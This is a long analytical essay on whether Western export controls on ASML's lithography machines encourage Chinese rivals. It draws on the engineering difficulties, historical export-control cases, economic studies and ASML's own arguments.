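Several people quoted on these projects warn against taking the announcements at face value. Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University, told Jo that China may publicise prototypes to persuade the United States that export controls are pointless. He said a Chinese DUV scanner had caused excitement a few years earlier, but he had yet to hear of anyone using it for mass production. CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* says that local governments, universities and firms exaggerate their progress because good news brings them recognition and money from Beijing.

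The CSIS example is an electron-beam machine from Hangzhou, which officials said could draw lines 8 nanometres wide. It draws patterns point by point, so it is far too slow for making chips in volume. This kind of scepticism applies well to SMEE and Langdao Silex, which publicised their own results, but less well to the Shenzhen and Aishengna projects, which became known through anonymous sources and whose owners have published nothing.

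### Why the mirrors are harder

Extra machines cannot make up for bad mirrors, because a mirror of the wrong shape blurs the pattern. A bump one nanometre high shortens the path of the light it reflects by two nanometres, about a seventh of EUV's 13.5-nanometre wavelength. Optical engineers usually want the errors of a whole system to stay below about a fourteenth of a wavelength. For EUV that is roughly one nanometre, shared among all the mirrors, so each surface has to be accurate to a fraction of a nanometre, about the size of an atom. DUV light has a wavelength 14 times longer, so its optics can tolerate larger errors.

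The maker then has to coat each mirror with dozens of alternating layers of molybdenum and silicon, each a few nanometres thick, because no single material reflects EUV well. Small flaws in the coating greatly reduce the light that reaches the wafer. If each mirror reflected 60% of the light instead of 70%, ten bounces would deliver only about a fifth as much. The mirrors therefore affect how many wafers the machine can process per hour as well as the sharpness of the pattern.

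Nikkei's *Can China build its own ASML?* calls the projection mirror in ASML's machine the smoothest surface humans ever made. Zeiss needs months to make its mirrors. Reuters' sources said the Shenzhen prototype lags behind ASML's machines largely because researchers have struggled to get optics like these. The Changchun Institute of Optics, Fine Mechanics and Physics, a state research institute, found a way to feed EUV light into the prototype's optical system, which made the machine operational in early 2025. The prototype's optics still need significant refinement.

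In March 2025 the institute offered lithography researchers with doctorates "uncapped" salaries and research grants of up to 4 million yuan ($560,000). It is uncertain whether such sums shorten the work, because a polishing team has to make mirrors, measure them and correct its methods many times, and each round can take months.

### What China can copy

In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019), a study of weapons, Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli argue that a latecomer can no longer catch up cheaply by copying the leader's technology, contrary to what scholars of international relations long assumed. Copying worked before the First World War, they say, when Germany soon built battleships to match Britain's. But modern weapons have so many interacting parts that much of the knowledge needed to build them lies in the experience of the organisations that make them, not in blueprints. Their modern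 example is China, which has struggled to match American stealth fighters despite its espionage.

*ASML's Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography and the Limits of Reverse Engineering in China* (Gilli, Gilli and colleagues, 2026) applies the argument to lithography. Taking apart an EUV machine could teach Chinese engineers about its components and some of its design choices, but it could not give them the skill to make all the parts work together, the lessons of years of trial and error, relationships with suppliers or the ability to keep the machine running. Small deviations in temperature, vibration or contamination can ruin the yield.

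One weak part can spoil a machine. Suppose six independent sources of error, such as the stage, the lens and the temperature control, each shift the pattern by 0.5 nanometres. Independent errors add up as the square root of the sum of their squares, so the total is about 1.2 nanometres. If one part is replaced with a copy that is off by 2 nanometres, the total rises to about 2.3, and the machine's overlay drops from the level of ASML's best immersion scanners to that of its older ones. In a real machine the errors also affect one another, so a team may have perfect copies of every part and still need years to tune them.

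China has found a partial way around this by hiring people who have the experience. According to Reuters, signing bonuses started at 3 million to 5 million yuan ($420,000 to $700,000), and some recruits worked under false names. The project sought out recently retired, Chinese-born ASML engineers, who knew the technology and were less constrained by professional ties. People with knowledge of the project said reverse-engineering the machines would have been nearly impossible without them. This fits the theory, since parts alone were not enough, but it also shows that money can buy some of the missing knowledge.

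ASML has limited means of stopping this. It restricts EUV knowledge to selected employees, who sign confidentiality agreements, but European privacy laws limit its ability to track people who leave. In 2019 it won an $845 million judgment against a former engineer accused of stealing trade secrets. He filed for bankruptcy and continues to operate in Beijing with the Chinese government's support, according to court documents.

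Former ASML staff can only bring a rival what ASML knows. Zeiss makes the mirrors, and much of the know-how for polishing and coating them has presumably stayed there. But ASML's own subsidiary makes the light source, and Lin Nan's team in Shanghai has filed eight patents on EUV sources in 18 months. This may be why the Shenzhen machine can produce EUV light but still has poor optics.

The project also salvages components from older ASML machines and buys others second-hand, sometimes through intermediary companies that hide the final buyer. The prototype reportedly contains export-restricted components from Nikon and Canon. Around 100 recent graduates disassemble and reassemble parts from DUV and EUV machines while a camera films each desk, and they earn a bonus for each successful reassembly. Chinese engineers would get more such practice if ASML had to stop servicing its scanners in China.

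By the same reasoning, even a complete EUV machine would be of limited help. If one had reached China, as the US Commerce Department suspected in June 2026 and ASML denied, Chinese engineers would have a working set of Zeiss mirrors, the part they most lack. They could measure the mirrors' exact shape but still wouldn't know how Zeiss makes them. They would also have only enough mirrors for one machine, which they would have to keep running without ASML.

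The theory applies less well to export controls because Gilli and colleagues write about matching a rival's machine at competitive performance and scale. An air force needs fighters about as good as its enemy's, but a Chinese chip factory that cannot buy from ASML needs only a scanner that works. Most of the knowledge that is hardest to copy concerns speed, reliability and cost, and the state can pay for shortfalls in these. The difficulty of imitation is therefore good evidence that ASML will keep its customers in Taiwan, South Korea and the United States. It is weaker evidence that China cannot make its own advanced chips, except where a shortfall stops the machine from printing a usable pattern at all, as poor mirrors may do.

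The immersion scanner has already surprised some people. South Korea's industry minister, Kim Jung-kwan, called the reports of it "shocking and faster than expected".

### The controls on parts

The controls also slow Chinese toolmakers, which have lost access to many foreign parts and much expert help since October 2022. In December 2024 the United States added SiCarrier to the Entity List. Reuters' sources, who had good reason to emphasize the Shenzhen project's progress, said that export restrictions had slowed China's progress towards self-sufficiency for years and had constrained Huawei's production of advanced chips.

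For lithography, this loss could currently outweigh the gain in customers. The immersion scanner that reached SMIC had a foreign lens, and in 2026 its maker already had customers but was waiting for components. Without the restrictions, Aishengna could presumably have bought lenses and lasers openly and got advice from the engineers who make them.

Without controls on ASML, few factories would have agreed to test Aishengna's machine. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the controls, so how much they have sped up Chinese development on balance is a matter of judgement. They have probably brought a Chinese immersion scanner forward by some years, but any gain in EUV is smaller and less certain because of the shortage of optics.

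The controls on parts also have gaps. Export-restricted Japanese components reached Shenzhen, Zeiss lenses reached Yuliangsheng, and Aishengna still imports critical parts from Japan. CSIS notes that the Trump administration has called for closing them. If Japan stopped supplying those parts, Aishengna would probably miss its target of twenty machines in 2027. Fujian Zhiqi Photonics and RSLaser would then gain captive customers, raising the question of whether a protected market can also produce rival lenses and lasers.

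## What earlier export controls did to their own suppliers

Before the lithography controls, governments had restricted other exports that their own firms dominated, with widely varying results. Buyers switched fastest when a second supplier was already in business. When there was none, or the product was hard to copy, the dominant supplier kept much of its position for years. No earlier case closely matches EUV. Immersion DUV has more in common with the cases in which the supplier lost its customers because of the controls.

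### American satellites, 1999–2014

In 1996 a Chinese rocket carrying the American-built satellite Intelsat 708 failed at launch. The American satellite makers Hughes and Loral allegedly helped the Chinese launch company find the causes of this failure and an earlier one, and officials feared that the advice had also improved China's missiles. In 1998 Congress put commercial satellites back under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the State Department's rules for exporting weapons. The change took effect in 1999 and covered sales to every country, including allies.

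The American share of the market then fell, though how much depends on the measure. These figures come from the U.S. Air Force's *Defense Industrial Base Assessment* (2007).

| Measure | Before the change | 1999–2001 | 2002–2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US share of satellite-manufacturing revenue | 63% (1996–98) | 52% | 42% |
| US share of commercial communications satellites launched | 84% (1994–98) | 79% | 65% |
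| The same, geostationary satellites only | 72% (1994–98) | 66% | 62% |
| European share of commercial communications satellites launched | 9% (1994–98) | 11% | 23% |

Geostationary satellites are the large, expensive ones that stay above a fixed point on the equator. They are probably the best guide, because big batches of small American satellites inflated the early figures for all orbits.

Companies told the Air Force's researchers that ITAR had cost them $2.35 billion in foreign sales between 2003 and 2006, mainly through slow licensing. The government refused fewer than 1% of applications. The losses averaged $588 million a year, in a world satellite market of about $10 billion. Even if every lost sale had been a satellite, the losses would explain only about 6 points of the 21-point fall in the American share. The companies may have missed some losses, since they could not count customers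 who never asked them for a bid.

The timing also suggests that the controls were only part of the cause. Satellite makers book revenue at launch, 20 to 30 months after the order, according to The Space Review's *The effects of export control on the space industry*. Customers had therefore ordered most of the satellites launched in 1999 and 2000 before the rules changed, yet the American share of revenue was already falling. The American share of orders, which do not have this lag, fell faster. American firms won 75% of contracts for geostationary satellites between 1995 and 1999 but only 38% in the first seven months of 2000, according to Via Satellite (2000). The 2000 figure covers few contracts, because the industry sells only a few dozen of these satellites a year.

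European firms took advantage of the change. From 2002 the French company Alcatel Space marketed satellites as "ITAR-free", meaning they contained no parts covered by the American rules and could be launched on Chinese rockets. Its market share rose from around 10% in 1998 to over 20% in 2004. An executive at Com Dev, a Canadian parts supplier, told Via Satellite (*ITAR*, 2008) that the company had bought a lot of American material before the change but had since reduced its dependence on it because of licensing delays.

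Hoffner (2020) argues in *The Myth of “ITAR-Free”* that critics blame the controls for too much. The American share fell during the telecoms crash and the 2001 recession, but was back to 69% by 2013, while the controls were still in force. By then Alcatel's successor, Thales Alenia Space, had dropped its ITAR-free line. According to SpaceNews, Thales said that American suppliers had been misclassifying hardware since about 2000, so satellites sold as free of controlled American parts had contained them all along. European firms had a strong commercial reason and more than a decade to replace those parts, but did not fully succeed.

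Between 1999 and the mid-2000s, no Chinese operator bought a satellite that was subject to the American rules, according to The Space Review. Chinese operators instead ordered at least six from European and Israeli firms. China also developed its own model, the DFH-4, and sold it to Nigeria and Venezuela. When the United States moved most commercial satellites out of ITAR in November 2014, it kept the ban on sales to China. The controls thus probably explain a minority of the temporary American loss worldwide and nearly all of the lasting loss in China.

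### Japan's chip materials, 2019–2023

In July 2019 Japan began requiring a separate export licence for each contract to sell three chip and display materials to South Korea. Tokyo said South Korea had mishandled sensitive goods, but news reports linked the decision to a dispute over compensation for wartime forced labour. The materials were hydrogen fluoride, which etches and cleans wafers; photoresist, the light-sensitive film that a scanner exposes; and fluorinated polyimide, a plastic film used in displays.

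South Korea bought 92% of its photoresist, 94% of its fluorinated polyimide and 44% of its etching gas from Japan in the first five months of 2019, according to CGTN's *What materials Tokyo put on export restriction list to S. Korea?* (2019). *The Impact of Export Controls on International Trade* (Makioka and Zhang, 2024) gives lower shares for 2018: 88%, 21% and 32%, respectively. Its figures use broad customs categories that include many ordinary grades, which probably explains most of the difference.

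Makioka and Zhang compared Japan's exports of the three materials to South Korea with its exports of similar products and its sales to other countries. Exports of hydrogen fluoride to South Korea fell by 96.8% in the third quarter of 2019 and were still depressed in 2021. South Korea's total imports barely changed, because its chipmakers bought more from the United States and Taiwan. ETNews reported that Japan's share of the country's hydrogen fluoride imports dropped from 42% to 4% within months. Korean firms also expanded their own production. The controls must explain nearly all of the fall, because it was so sudden.

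Japan's photoresist exports to South Korea, by contrast, did not fall measurably. Japan had restricted only the kind used in EUV lithography, which was less than 1% of the customs category by weight. But South Korea's photoresist imports from Belgium rose about tenfold in value in the same quarter. The price per kilogram rose much more than the quantity, so Makioka and Zhang infer that the shipments included expensive EUV photoresist. Samsung had started buying from a Belgian joint venture between the Japanese firm JSR and the research centre IMEC, which let it avoid the Japanese controls while still using partly Japanese technology.

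Tokyo allowed three-year licences for some photoresist sales in December 2019 and ended the measures in March 2023. The contrast between the materials comes partly from the rules. Hydrogen fluoride can be used to make chemical weapons, so officials checked it more strictly, and the controls covered more of that trade.

### China's rare earths, 2010–2015

In 2010 China mined roughly 97% of the world's rare earths, a group of metals used in strong magnets and many electronic parts. That year it cut its export quotas by about 40%. In September, after Japan detained the captain of a Chinese fishing boat near disputed islands, shipments to Japan reportedly stopped for about two months. China abolished the quotas in 2015 after losing a case at the World Trade Organization.

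Rare-earth prices soared in 2011, and Japan helped finance the Australian producer Lynas as an alternative to Chinese supply. A 2025 study by Alfaro and colleagues, summarised in *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026), found that innovation and exports surged outside China in the industries that use rare earths most heavily.

Even so, Japan depends on China for rare earths. By the estimates usually quoted, China's share of Japanese rare-earth imports fell from about 90% in 2010 to about 60% a decade later. Japan still relied almost completely on China for the heavy rare earths used in heat-resistant magnets. China also refines around 90% of the world's rare earths, and its newer controls affect Western firms, including ASML.

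The chemistry of rare earth refining was well known in 2010, but the process is dirty and costly. When prices fell again after the crisis, new producers struggled to compete, and the American mining company Molycorp went bankrupt in 2015. A monopolist that resumes sales can win back much of what it lost, even after seriously alarming its buyers.

### Intel processors, 2015

On 18 February 2015 the United States added four Chinese supercomputing institutions to the Entity List, Electronics360 reported. American agencies said they believed the institutions' machines were being used in work on nuclear explosives. Officials had already refused Intel a licence to supply more chips, according to eWeek's *U.S. Blocks Intel From Supplying Chips for Chinese Supercomputers*. Tianhe-2, then the world's fastest computer, ran entirely on Intel processors and was due to double in size that year by adding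 more of them.

In June 2016 China unveiled the Sunway TaihuLight, which ranked first in the world at 93 petaflops (93 million billion calculations a second), nearly three times the speed of Tianhe-2. It used 40,960 processors designed and made in China. TOP500's *China Tops Supercomputer Rankings with New 93-Petaflop Machine* rated the processor on a par with Intel's Xeon Phi, the kind of chip the embargo had blocked.

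The ban cannot have started the work, because only 16 months separate the listing from the finished machine, and the developers had worked on the chip in the five years since their previous computer came online. China's plan for a machine of this size also predated the ban, although observers had expected it to use American chips, according to CIO's *China builds world's fastest supercomputer without U.S. chips*. The ban had a clearer effect on Tianhe-2, whose operators later upgraded it with Chinese accelerator chips in place of Intel's. According to TOP500, the embargo also led to a more concerted Chinese effort to make such processors.

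Intel lost very little elsewhere. The share of the 500 ranked computers that used its processors rose from about 86% in November 2014 to about 91% in June 2016. TaihuLight lost first place to an American machine in June 2018 and ranked 24th in November 2025, still in its original configuration, according to Lafayette's *National Supercomputing Centre and Sunway TaihuLight*. The United States put TaihuLight's chip designers on the Entity List in 2021.

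### Studies of many firms at once

A single case cannot show what would have happened without the controls. Economists can estimate this better by comparing affected firms or regions with similar unaffected ones.

The best-known historical study, published by Réka Juhász in 2018, is about France's attempt to shut British goods out of continental Europe during the Napoleonic Wars. Smugglers still brought in British cotton yarn, but mostly through southern Europe, so it became much harder to get in the north of the French Empire than in the south. Juhász found that the better-protected regions built up more mechanised cotton spinning and still had more of it decades after the blockade ended. The French already knew how to build and run the machines, so protection spread an existing technology. The buyers' own government also closed the market itself, as Beijing now does with its 50% rule for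 chipmaking equipment.

The closest modern test is Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries*. In 2007 the United States restricted sales to China of goods with possible military uses. BIS had proposed 77 product categories and dropped 18 of them after a review. Liu and colleagues compared Chinese firms that had imported the restricted products with firms that had imported only the dropped ones:

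- Imports of the restricted products from the United States fell by 89.5%, and imports from the whole world by 55.4%, so other countries did not fill the gap.
- Research spending at the firms rose by 49.1%, and their patent applications by 41.3%.
- Among Chinese suppliers that had sold such products to these firms, patent applications in the restricted technologies rose by 361%.

The last figure needs some caution. The chance that a supplier applied for any such patent rose by only 4.4 percentage points, so the starting number was probably small. BIS also dropped products partly because other countries sold them, and buyers of those products had less reason to innovate anyway.

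Studies disagree about how the Entity List affected innovation at the firms on it. *Technological Decoupling?* (Cao, de Nicola and colleagues, 2024), a World Bank paper, matched 182 Chinese companies on the list with similar companies that were not, and found that listing reduced the number and quality of their patents. The whole decline came from firms that had previously worked with American inventors. *The Impact of U.S. Entity List on Enterprise Innovation in China* (Zhang, Lee and Lou, 2025) instead found that patent applications and research spending rose at Entity List companies traded on China's domestic stock markets between 2017 and 2022. The studies used different samples, and neither shows whether the patents led to working products.

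Albertson and colleagues estimate that listing cuts a Chinese firm's revenue by 58%, its employment by 33% and its assets by 36%, though it does not usually drive the firm out of business. A firm that shrinks this much can still put more effort into research.

The evidence on domestic suppliers is more consistent. It also matters more for lithography, because ASML's would-be rivals supply the factories that the controls target. Cao and colleagues found a modest rise in patents in the fields that supply listed firms with technology, and Liu and colleagues found a much larger rise for 2007. *Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, found that listed Chinese firms replaced American suppliers with Chinese ones and ended up with about as many suppliers as before.

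Crosignani and colleagues mainly studied American suppliers, following 156 whose Chinese customers the US government had put on its control lists. The suppliers' share prices fell by an average of 2.5% relative to the market in the weeks around the announcement, a total loss of about $130 billion. Their revenue fell by 8.6% and their employment by 6.6%. They also dropped Chinese customers who were not on any list, and in the following three years found no new customers at home or in allied countries to make up for the losses. Their capital spending did not fall significantly.

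CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* looked at 30 leading American and allied chip companies and found no substantial evidence that the controls had hurt their innovation. Lost sales may take longer than a few years to show up in research.

Foreign competitors, meanwhile, sold more to the Chinese firms. Crosignani and colleagues give the example of ASML, which sold more machines to Chinese companies while American controls kept those companies from American technology. *Throwing sand in the chips* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026) estimates that American controls raised equipment exports to China by 66% on average across other producing countries, and by 139% from the European Union. The data run to August 2024, so the European figure probably includes purchases that Chinese factories rushed to make before the Dutch rules tightened.

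Defenders of the controls draw a different lesson from these losses. CSIS's *Back & Forth 5*, a reply to one of Crosignani's co-authors, argues that what matters is a firm's position relative to its competitors, so controls must block foreign sources as well as American ones. Controls on EUV machines meet this condition because ASML is the only source.

### Four conditions

The cases differ mainly in whether another supplier already existed, how hard the product was to copy, how large a market the controls left to rivals, and how long the controls lasted.

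| Case | Another supplier | Difficulty of copying | Shielded market | Duration | Result for the dominant supplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US satellites | Yes, in Europe | High, but Europeans already built them | China, and buyers elsewhere who disliked ITAR | 15 years; China still barred | Lost share, then recovered outside China |
| Japanese hydrogen fluoride | Yes, in several countries | Moderate | South Korea's chipmakers | Under 4 years | Lost almost all sales to South Korea at first |
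| Japanese EUV photoresist | A part-Japanese plant in Belgium | High | South Korea's chipmakers | Eased within months | Little lasting loss |
| Chinese rare earths | Very few | Moderate, but dirty and costly | Importers worldwide | About 5 years | Still supplies most of Japan's imports |
| Intel processors | Chinese chips in development | High | A few state computing centres | Since 2015 | Lost those centres, kept the wider market |
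| ASML's EUV | None | Extreme | All advanced chipmaking in China | Since 2019 | No rival on sale |
| ASML's immersion DUV | Nikon, and Chinese machines on trial | High | China, the largest buyer | Since 2023 for the best models | Still sells older models to China |

The size of the shielded market and the length of the controls favour a Chinese rival in EUV, but the lack of another supplier and the difficulty of copying the technology weigh heavily against one. In the earlier cases, the availability of other suppliers and the difficulty of copying did more to determine how quickly buyers switched. Hydrogen fluoride buyers switched within one quarter because other suppliers were already selling it, whereas rare earth buyers switched slowly over a decade, even though buyers around the world wanted alternatives.

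Immersion DUV meets more of the conditions. Most of ASML's immersion scanners went to China in 2024, and a Chinese-made scanner has reached factory trials. Nikon is a weaker alternative for Chinese chipmakers than Alcatel was for satellite buyers, because Japan has export controls of its own. A Chinese factory that loses access to ASML's older models would therefore have fewer alternatives than a satellite operator had in 2000, and more reason to accept a poor domestic machine.

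### Where the comparison breaks down

The American satellite rules annoyed customers everywhere, so European firms could win orders from Canada and the Arab world as well as from China. The lithography controls in practice apply to China, and they give TSMC and Samsung no reason to avoid ASML. The satellite case therefore probably overstates the danger to ASML's sales outside China, but it may understate the danger inside China. A Chinese scanner maker would have far more customers to learn from than the builders of China's DFH-4 satellite did. Chinese operators placed at least six satellite orders abroad in the years after 1999, while Chinese factories buy dozens of immersion scanners.

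Lithography machines also differ from the other restricted products in that factories use them to make things. China could design a substitute for Intel's chips and manufacture it at home when its factories could still buy foreign equipment. A company trying to replace ASML's machines faces controls on parts too, and has no earlier generation of Chinese EUV machines to work from.

In several cases, the government that imposed the restriction backed down. Japan eased its photoresist rules within six months, and China dropped its rare-earth quotas in 2015, after which cheap supplies made alternatives less attractive. The EUV ban has lasted seven years with no sign of ending, so a Chinese EUV maker need not worry that ASML will undercut it, as developers of immersion scanners must.

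Finally, the famous cases are a biased sample. People remember the satellites and TaihuLight because a substitute appeared, and they rarely write about restrictions that produced none. A rival that appears after a control may have emerged anyway, as Chinese solar panels and electric cars came to dominate without export controls.

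## Selling older machines to keep China dependent

If export controls create a rival by giving it customers, one remedy is for ASML to keep supplying those customers. Some people in the lithography industry want governments to ban exports of the best machines to China but let ASML keep selling good ones, so that Chinese factories have little reason to try a domestic scanner. Dutch policy already works roughly this way. Dutch licensing rules only partly curb ASML's immersion sales to China (van Gerven, 2026, *US bill targets ASML's immersion business in China with expanded export curbs*), while the MATCH Act would ban them all.

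Another way to keep China dependent is to sell it chips but not the machines to make them. *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains*, a CSET brief (Khan, 2021), recommended that the United States and its allies deny China both EUV and immersion scanners but broadly allow exports of advanced chips for peaceful, commercial uses. A country that cannot make advanced chips must buy each new generation abroad, and the sellers can refuse military buyers. Under ASML's strategy, China would make its own chips on foreign machines. The two strategies conflict on immersion scanners, so the goal of keeping China dependent doesn't settle whether to sell them.

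### ASML's case, from Wennink to Fouquet

Peter Wennink, who led ASML until April 2024, argued against a broad ban on DUV machines in January 2023, while the American, Dutch and Japanese governments were negotiating. He warned that it could disrupt supply chains for everything from cars and smartphones to energy infrastructure, according to Fortune (2023). That month he also told Bloomberg that China would develop the machines itself if it could not buy them.

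His successor, Christophe Fouquet, has been more outspoken (van Gerven 2025, *ASML boss calls for European pushback against US*). In July 2024 Fouquet told the German newspaper Handelsblatt that the West urgently needed chips made in China and that it made "no sense to stop someone from producing something that you need" (quoted in English in Table.Media's *Chips*, 2024). He also said China was a decade behind the United States in chip technology and that he expected it to struggle to recreate EUV machines (Fortune 2024).

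That September he told investors in New York that the American campaign had become more "economically motivated". But he also said that the existing restrictions were slowing Chinese chipmaking (Sterling, *ASML CEO*, 2024). In 2026 he talked more about competitors, warning in May that tighter curbs would push China towards building competing tools, according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times (*ASML CEO says tighter curbs to push China toward creating competing tools*, 2026). He repeated the warning in September, this time about trade restrictions in general (ПРАЙМ, *Глава ASML предупредил о последствиях чрезмерных ограничений на торговлю*, 2026).

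These statements are more consistent than they may seem, because a control can slow China's chipmakers this year and still help its toolmakers over the next ten years. Fouquet's doubts about a Chinese EUV machine also explain why ASML mainly objects to further limits on DUV, where a rival is more plausible.

Roger Dassen, ASML's finance chief, criticised the MATCH Act on 14 October 2026. He said Washington wanted to deny China eleven-year-old technology while China was importing considerable quantities of 3- and 4-nanometre chips. He added that the bill might even lead Chinese firms to illegally copy Western technology faster (Nieuws.nl, *ASML kritisch op Amerikaans exportverbod*, 2026).

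Dassen's point about imported chips is a fair criticism of a policy that aims to keep advanced chips out of China. It is a weaker criticism of Khan's strategy, in which China imports advanced chips because it cannot make them.

Fouquet made this argument most fully in an interview with the programme Future Proof, which 凤凰网's *ASML CEO富凯：我们注重商业信誉！彻查全球314台EUV光刻机后无一台在中国大陆* (2026) summarises. He said that controls should protect the most advanced technology, but that cutting a country off from the global supply chain entirely would only make it redouble its own efforts. He said that ASML had held close to 100% of the Chinese lithography market for nearly 30 years, and that selling China machines more than ten years behind the frontier would preserve the technological gap and leave room for business.

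The figure of nearly 100% is probably too high for lithography as a whole. A supply-chain executive told Nikkei that most Chinese production lines used machines from ASML or Nikon. ASML's dominance in China also does not prove that its sales kept Chinese rivals out, because scanners may have been too hard for Chinese firms to build even if ASML had not been selling them.

A ten-year gap in machines can also leave a smaller gap in chips. SMIC used multi-patterning on older scanners to make 7-nanometre chips, and was selling them four years after TSMC began making its own in volume.

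### What ASML stands to lose

JPMorgan analysts estimate that the MATCH Act would cut ASML's revenue by 10% and its earnings per share by about 12% (Pascoe, 2026, *JP Morgan analysts say US law will cut ASML revenue by 10%*). The Dutch technology site IO+ estimates that up to $9 billion of sales are at risk, nearly all the revenue ASML expects from China this year (*ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act*, 2026). The estimates differ so much partly because the bill would still allow sales of dry scanners, and ASML could sell some of the blocked machines to other customers.

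In July 2024 Dassen played down the importance of Chinese sales. He told analysts that ASML's forecasts had no specific China element and depended on worldwide demand for wafers, so it did not matter which country the wafers were made in. Gregory Allen quotes this in his CSIS paper. If Dassen was right, a ban would cost ASML much less in the long run than its current Chinese revenue suggests, as long as no Chinese rival appeared.

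A Chinese rival would hurt ASML more than a few years of lost sales, so the company has good reason to think hard about what would create one. But its interests differ from those of the governments that impose the controls. ASML loses when a Chinese factory buys a Chinese scanner, even if the factory makes only chips for washing machines. The American government worries about Chinese AI chips, including those that SMIC makes on ASML's scanners.

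### The Nikon argument

An anonymous engineer who says they have worked in chip lithography for 30 years makes a version of this argument from outside ASML. In *Lithography War*, an essay of 23 November, @lithos_graphein (2026) writes that Nikon, ASML's Japanese competitor, builds immersion scanners as good as ASML's but still cannot get them into advanced factories. If an experienced company with a good machine cannot displace ASML, a Chinese start-up with a worse one has little chance while ASML is still selling. The engineer therefore wants the allies to let China buy some immersion scanners "forever".

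The essay attributes ASML's position to control over the tool's specification. One plausible reason this matters is that a factory tunes its masks, light-sensitive film and corrections for small errors to the scanners it has. Any new machine has to print layers that line up with those from the existing scanners, and the factory risks lower yield while finding out whether they do.

Nikon's published figures broadly support the claim that its scanners are comparable to ASML's. Nikon lists its NSR-S636E with a resolution of 38 nanometres, a lens aperture of 1.35 and an output of at least 280 wafers an hour. The resolution and aperture match those of ASML's NXT:2000i. The output is within the range of 275 to 330 that Fedasiuk and Torres give for the NXT:1980Fi series, the machines China mostly buys. Nikon's stated overlay of 2.1 nanometres or better is between two of its machines, so it can't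 be compared directly with the 1.50 nanometres in the Dutch rules, which applies to layers printed by a single machine. The published figures also don't show how often a scanner breaks down.

James's *Nikon uses lower pricing and in-house manufacturing* says that Nikon recently reported shipping only 11 scanners that use 193-nanometre light, whereas ASML shipped 131 immersion scanners in 2025. Nikon's new president, Yasuhiro Ohmura, plans to undercut ASML's prices to win customers back and says that talks with some American and Asian chipmakers are close to producing purchase orders. If those chipmakers buy, the engineer's claim that good machines cannot get past ASML will look too strong.

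Nikon's experience is also an imperfect guide to how a Chinese toolmaker would fare. No government is pressing TSMC or Samsung to buy Nikon's scanners or offering to cover the losses while a factory learns to use them. Nikon's trouble shows how hard it is to compete with ASML for customers who choose on cost, but SMIC's choices are partly political. It has taken a Chinese immersion scanner for trials even though it can still buy some ASML immersion scanners.

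The engineer has no declared financial interest in the outcome, but is anonymous, so this can't be checked. The essay's sharpest objection to the MATCH Act is about servicing. The engineer thinks ASML must keep servicing its machines so that Chinese toolmakers do not get free access to them. *Washington's Overlooked Leverage Over China's Chip Ambitions* (Chiu, 2026) argues instead that allied servicing helps China develop its own scanners faster.

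### Supplying just enough to keep a rival out

The economic idea behind the strategy is entry deterrence. A newcomer enters a market only if it expects to earn back the fixed cost of getting started. An established firm can deter entry by selling more than it otherwise would, which lowers the price and leaves the newcomer too little business to recover that cost.

In an invented example, Chinese buyers pay a price of 100 − Q per scanner when the industry sells Q scanners a year. Each scanner costs 20 to build. A newcomer also has fixed costs of 100 a year for research and staff. If the established firm sells q scanners, the newcomer does best by selling (80 − q) ÷ 2, which gives it a profit of

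((80 − q) ÷ 2)² − 100

This profit falls to zero when q reaches 60. A monopolist facing no threat of entry would sell 40 scanners at a price of 60 and earn 1,600. If it still sold 40 after a newcomer entered, the newcomer would sell 20, the price would drop to 40 and the monopolist would earn 800. By selling 60 from the start, it earns 1,200 and keeps the rival out. This costs it 400, less than the 800 it would lose by letting the rival in.

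The calculation changes if a government pays some of the newcomer's fixed costs.

| Yearly subsidy to the newcomer | Scanners the established firm must sell to keep it out | Price | Established firm's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 1,200 |
| 75 | 70 | 30 | 700 |
| 100 | 80 | 20 | 0 |

If the newcomer receives a subsidy of 75, the established firm would rather let it in and earn 800. If the subsidy is 100, the established firm could keep the newcomer out only by selling at cost. A company protecting its own profits will therefore stop deterring a rival once the rival's government subsidy is large enough, and China's government is willing to subsidise.

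The example leaves out learning, which strengthens the case for the strategy. A scanner maker improves its machine by watching customers use it. If it loses its first few customers, it loses their fault reports as well as their revenue, and subsidies can replace only the revenue.

But deterrence also needs a supplier who can flood the market, and ASML expects to be short of machines until at least 2028.

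Selling older machines deters a newcomer only if it also believes that the supply will last. Developing a scanner takes many years, so investors care less about what ASML sells today than about what it will be able to sell when their machine is ready. Since 2018 Washington has given them repeated reasons to expect a ban. Sanne van der Lugt, a researcher affiliated with the Leiden Asia Center, told Reuters that Chinese firms "already do not really trust" Dutch technology to be available in the long run (Sterling, *China's chip tool push shows ASML caught in US-China squeeze*).

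The engineer's "forever" is thus the hardest part of the strategy to deliver, because even if the MATCH Act fails, a later Congress could pass a similar law, and no American president can promise that it won't.

### Solar cells and electric cars

Allen opposes the strategy, arguing that China has come to dominate industries in which foreigners sold to it freely. Foreign solar equipment was freely available in China, but Chinese companies still displaced it. The machines that make solar cells are similar in many ways to those that process silicon wafers for chips, though less sophisticated, and the Chinese firm Naura is a leading domestic maker of both.

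Foreign business helped train Chinese competitors in electric cars. Tesla expanded into manufacturing in China in late 2018 and worked closely with local suppliers such as the battery maker CATL. More than 60 of those suppliers joined its global supply chain. The New York Times reported in April 2024 that most of Tesla's early Chinese employees now worked for Chinese competitors. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said that without trade barriers Chinese carmakers would "pretty much demolish" most others.

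Allen sees the same process in chipmaking. Toolmakers train their customers, and before October 2022 they sometimes also helped plan factories and fix the equipment. Some foreign companies did contract research on advanced chip processes for Chinese clients.

The Tesla example fits ASML poorly because Tesla built cars in Shanghai from Chinese parts, while ASML builds its scanners in the Netherlands with German lenses and sells Chinese customers the finished machine. Those customers learn to run a scanner, which is different from learning to make one. The nearest equivalent to Tesla's factory would be an ASML plant in Shanghai that bought its lenses and stages from Chinese firms.

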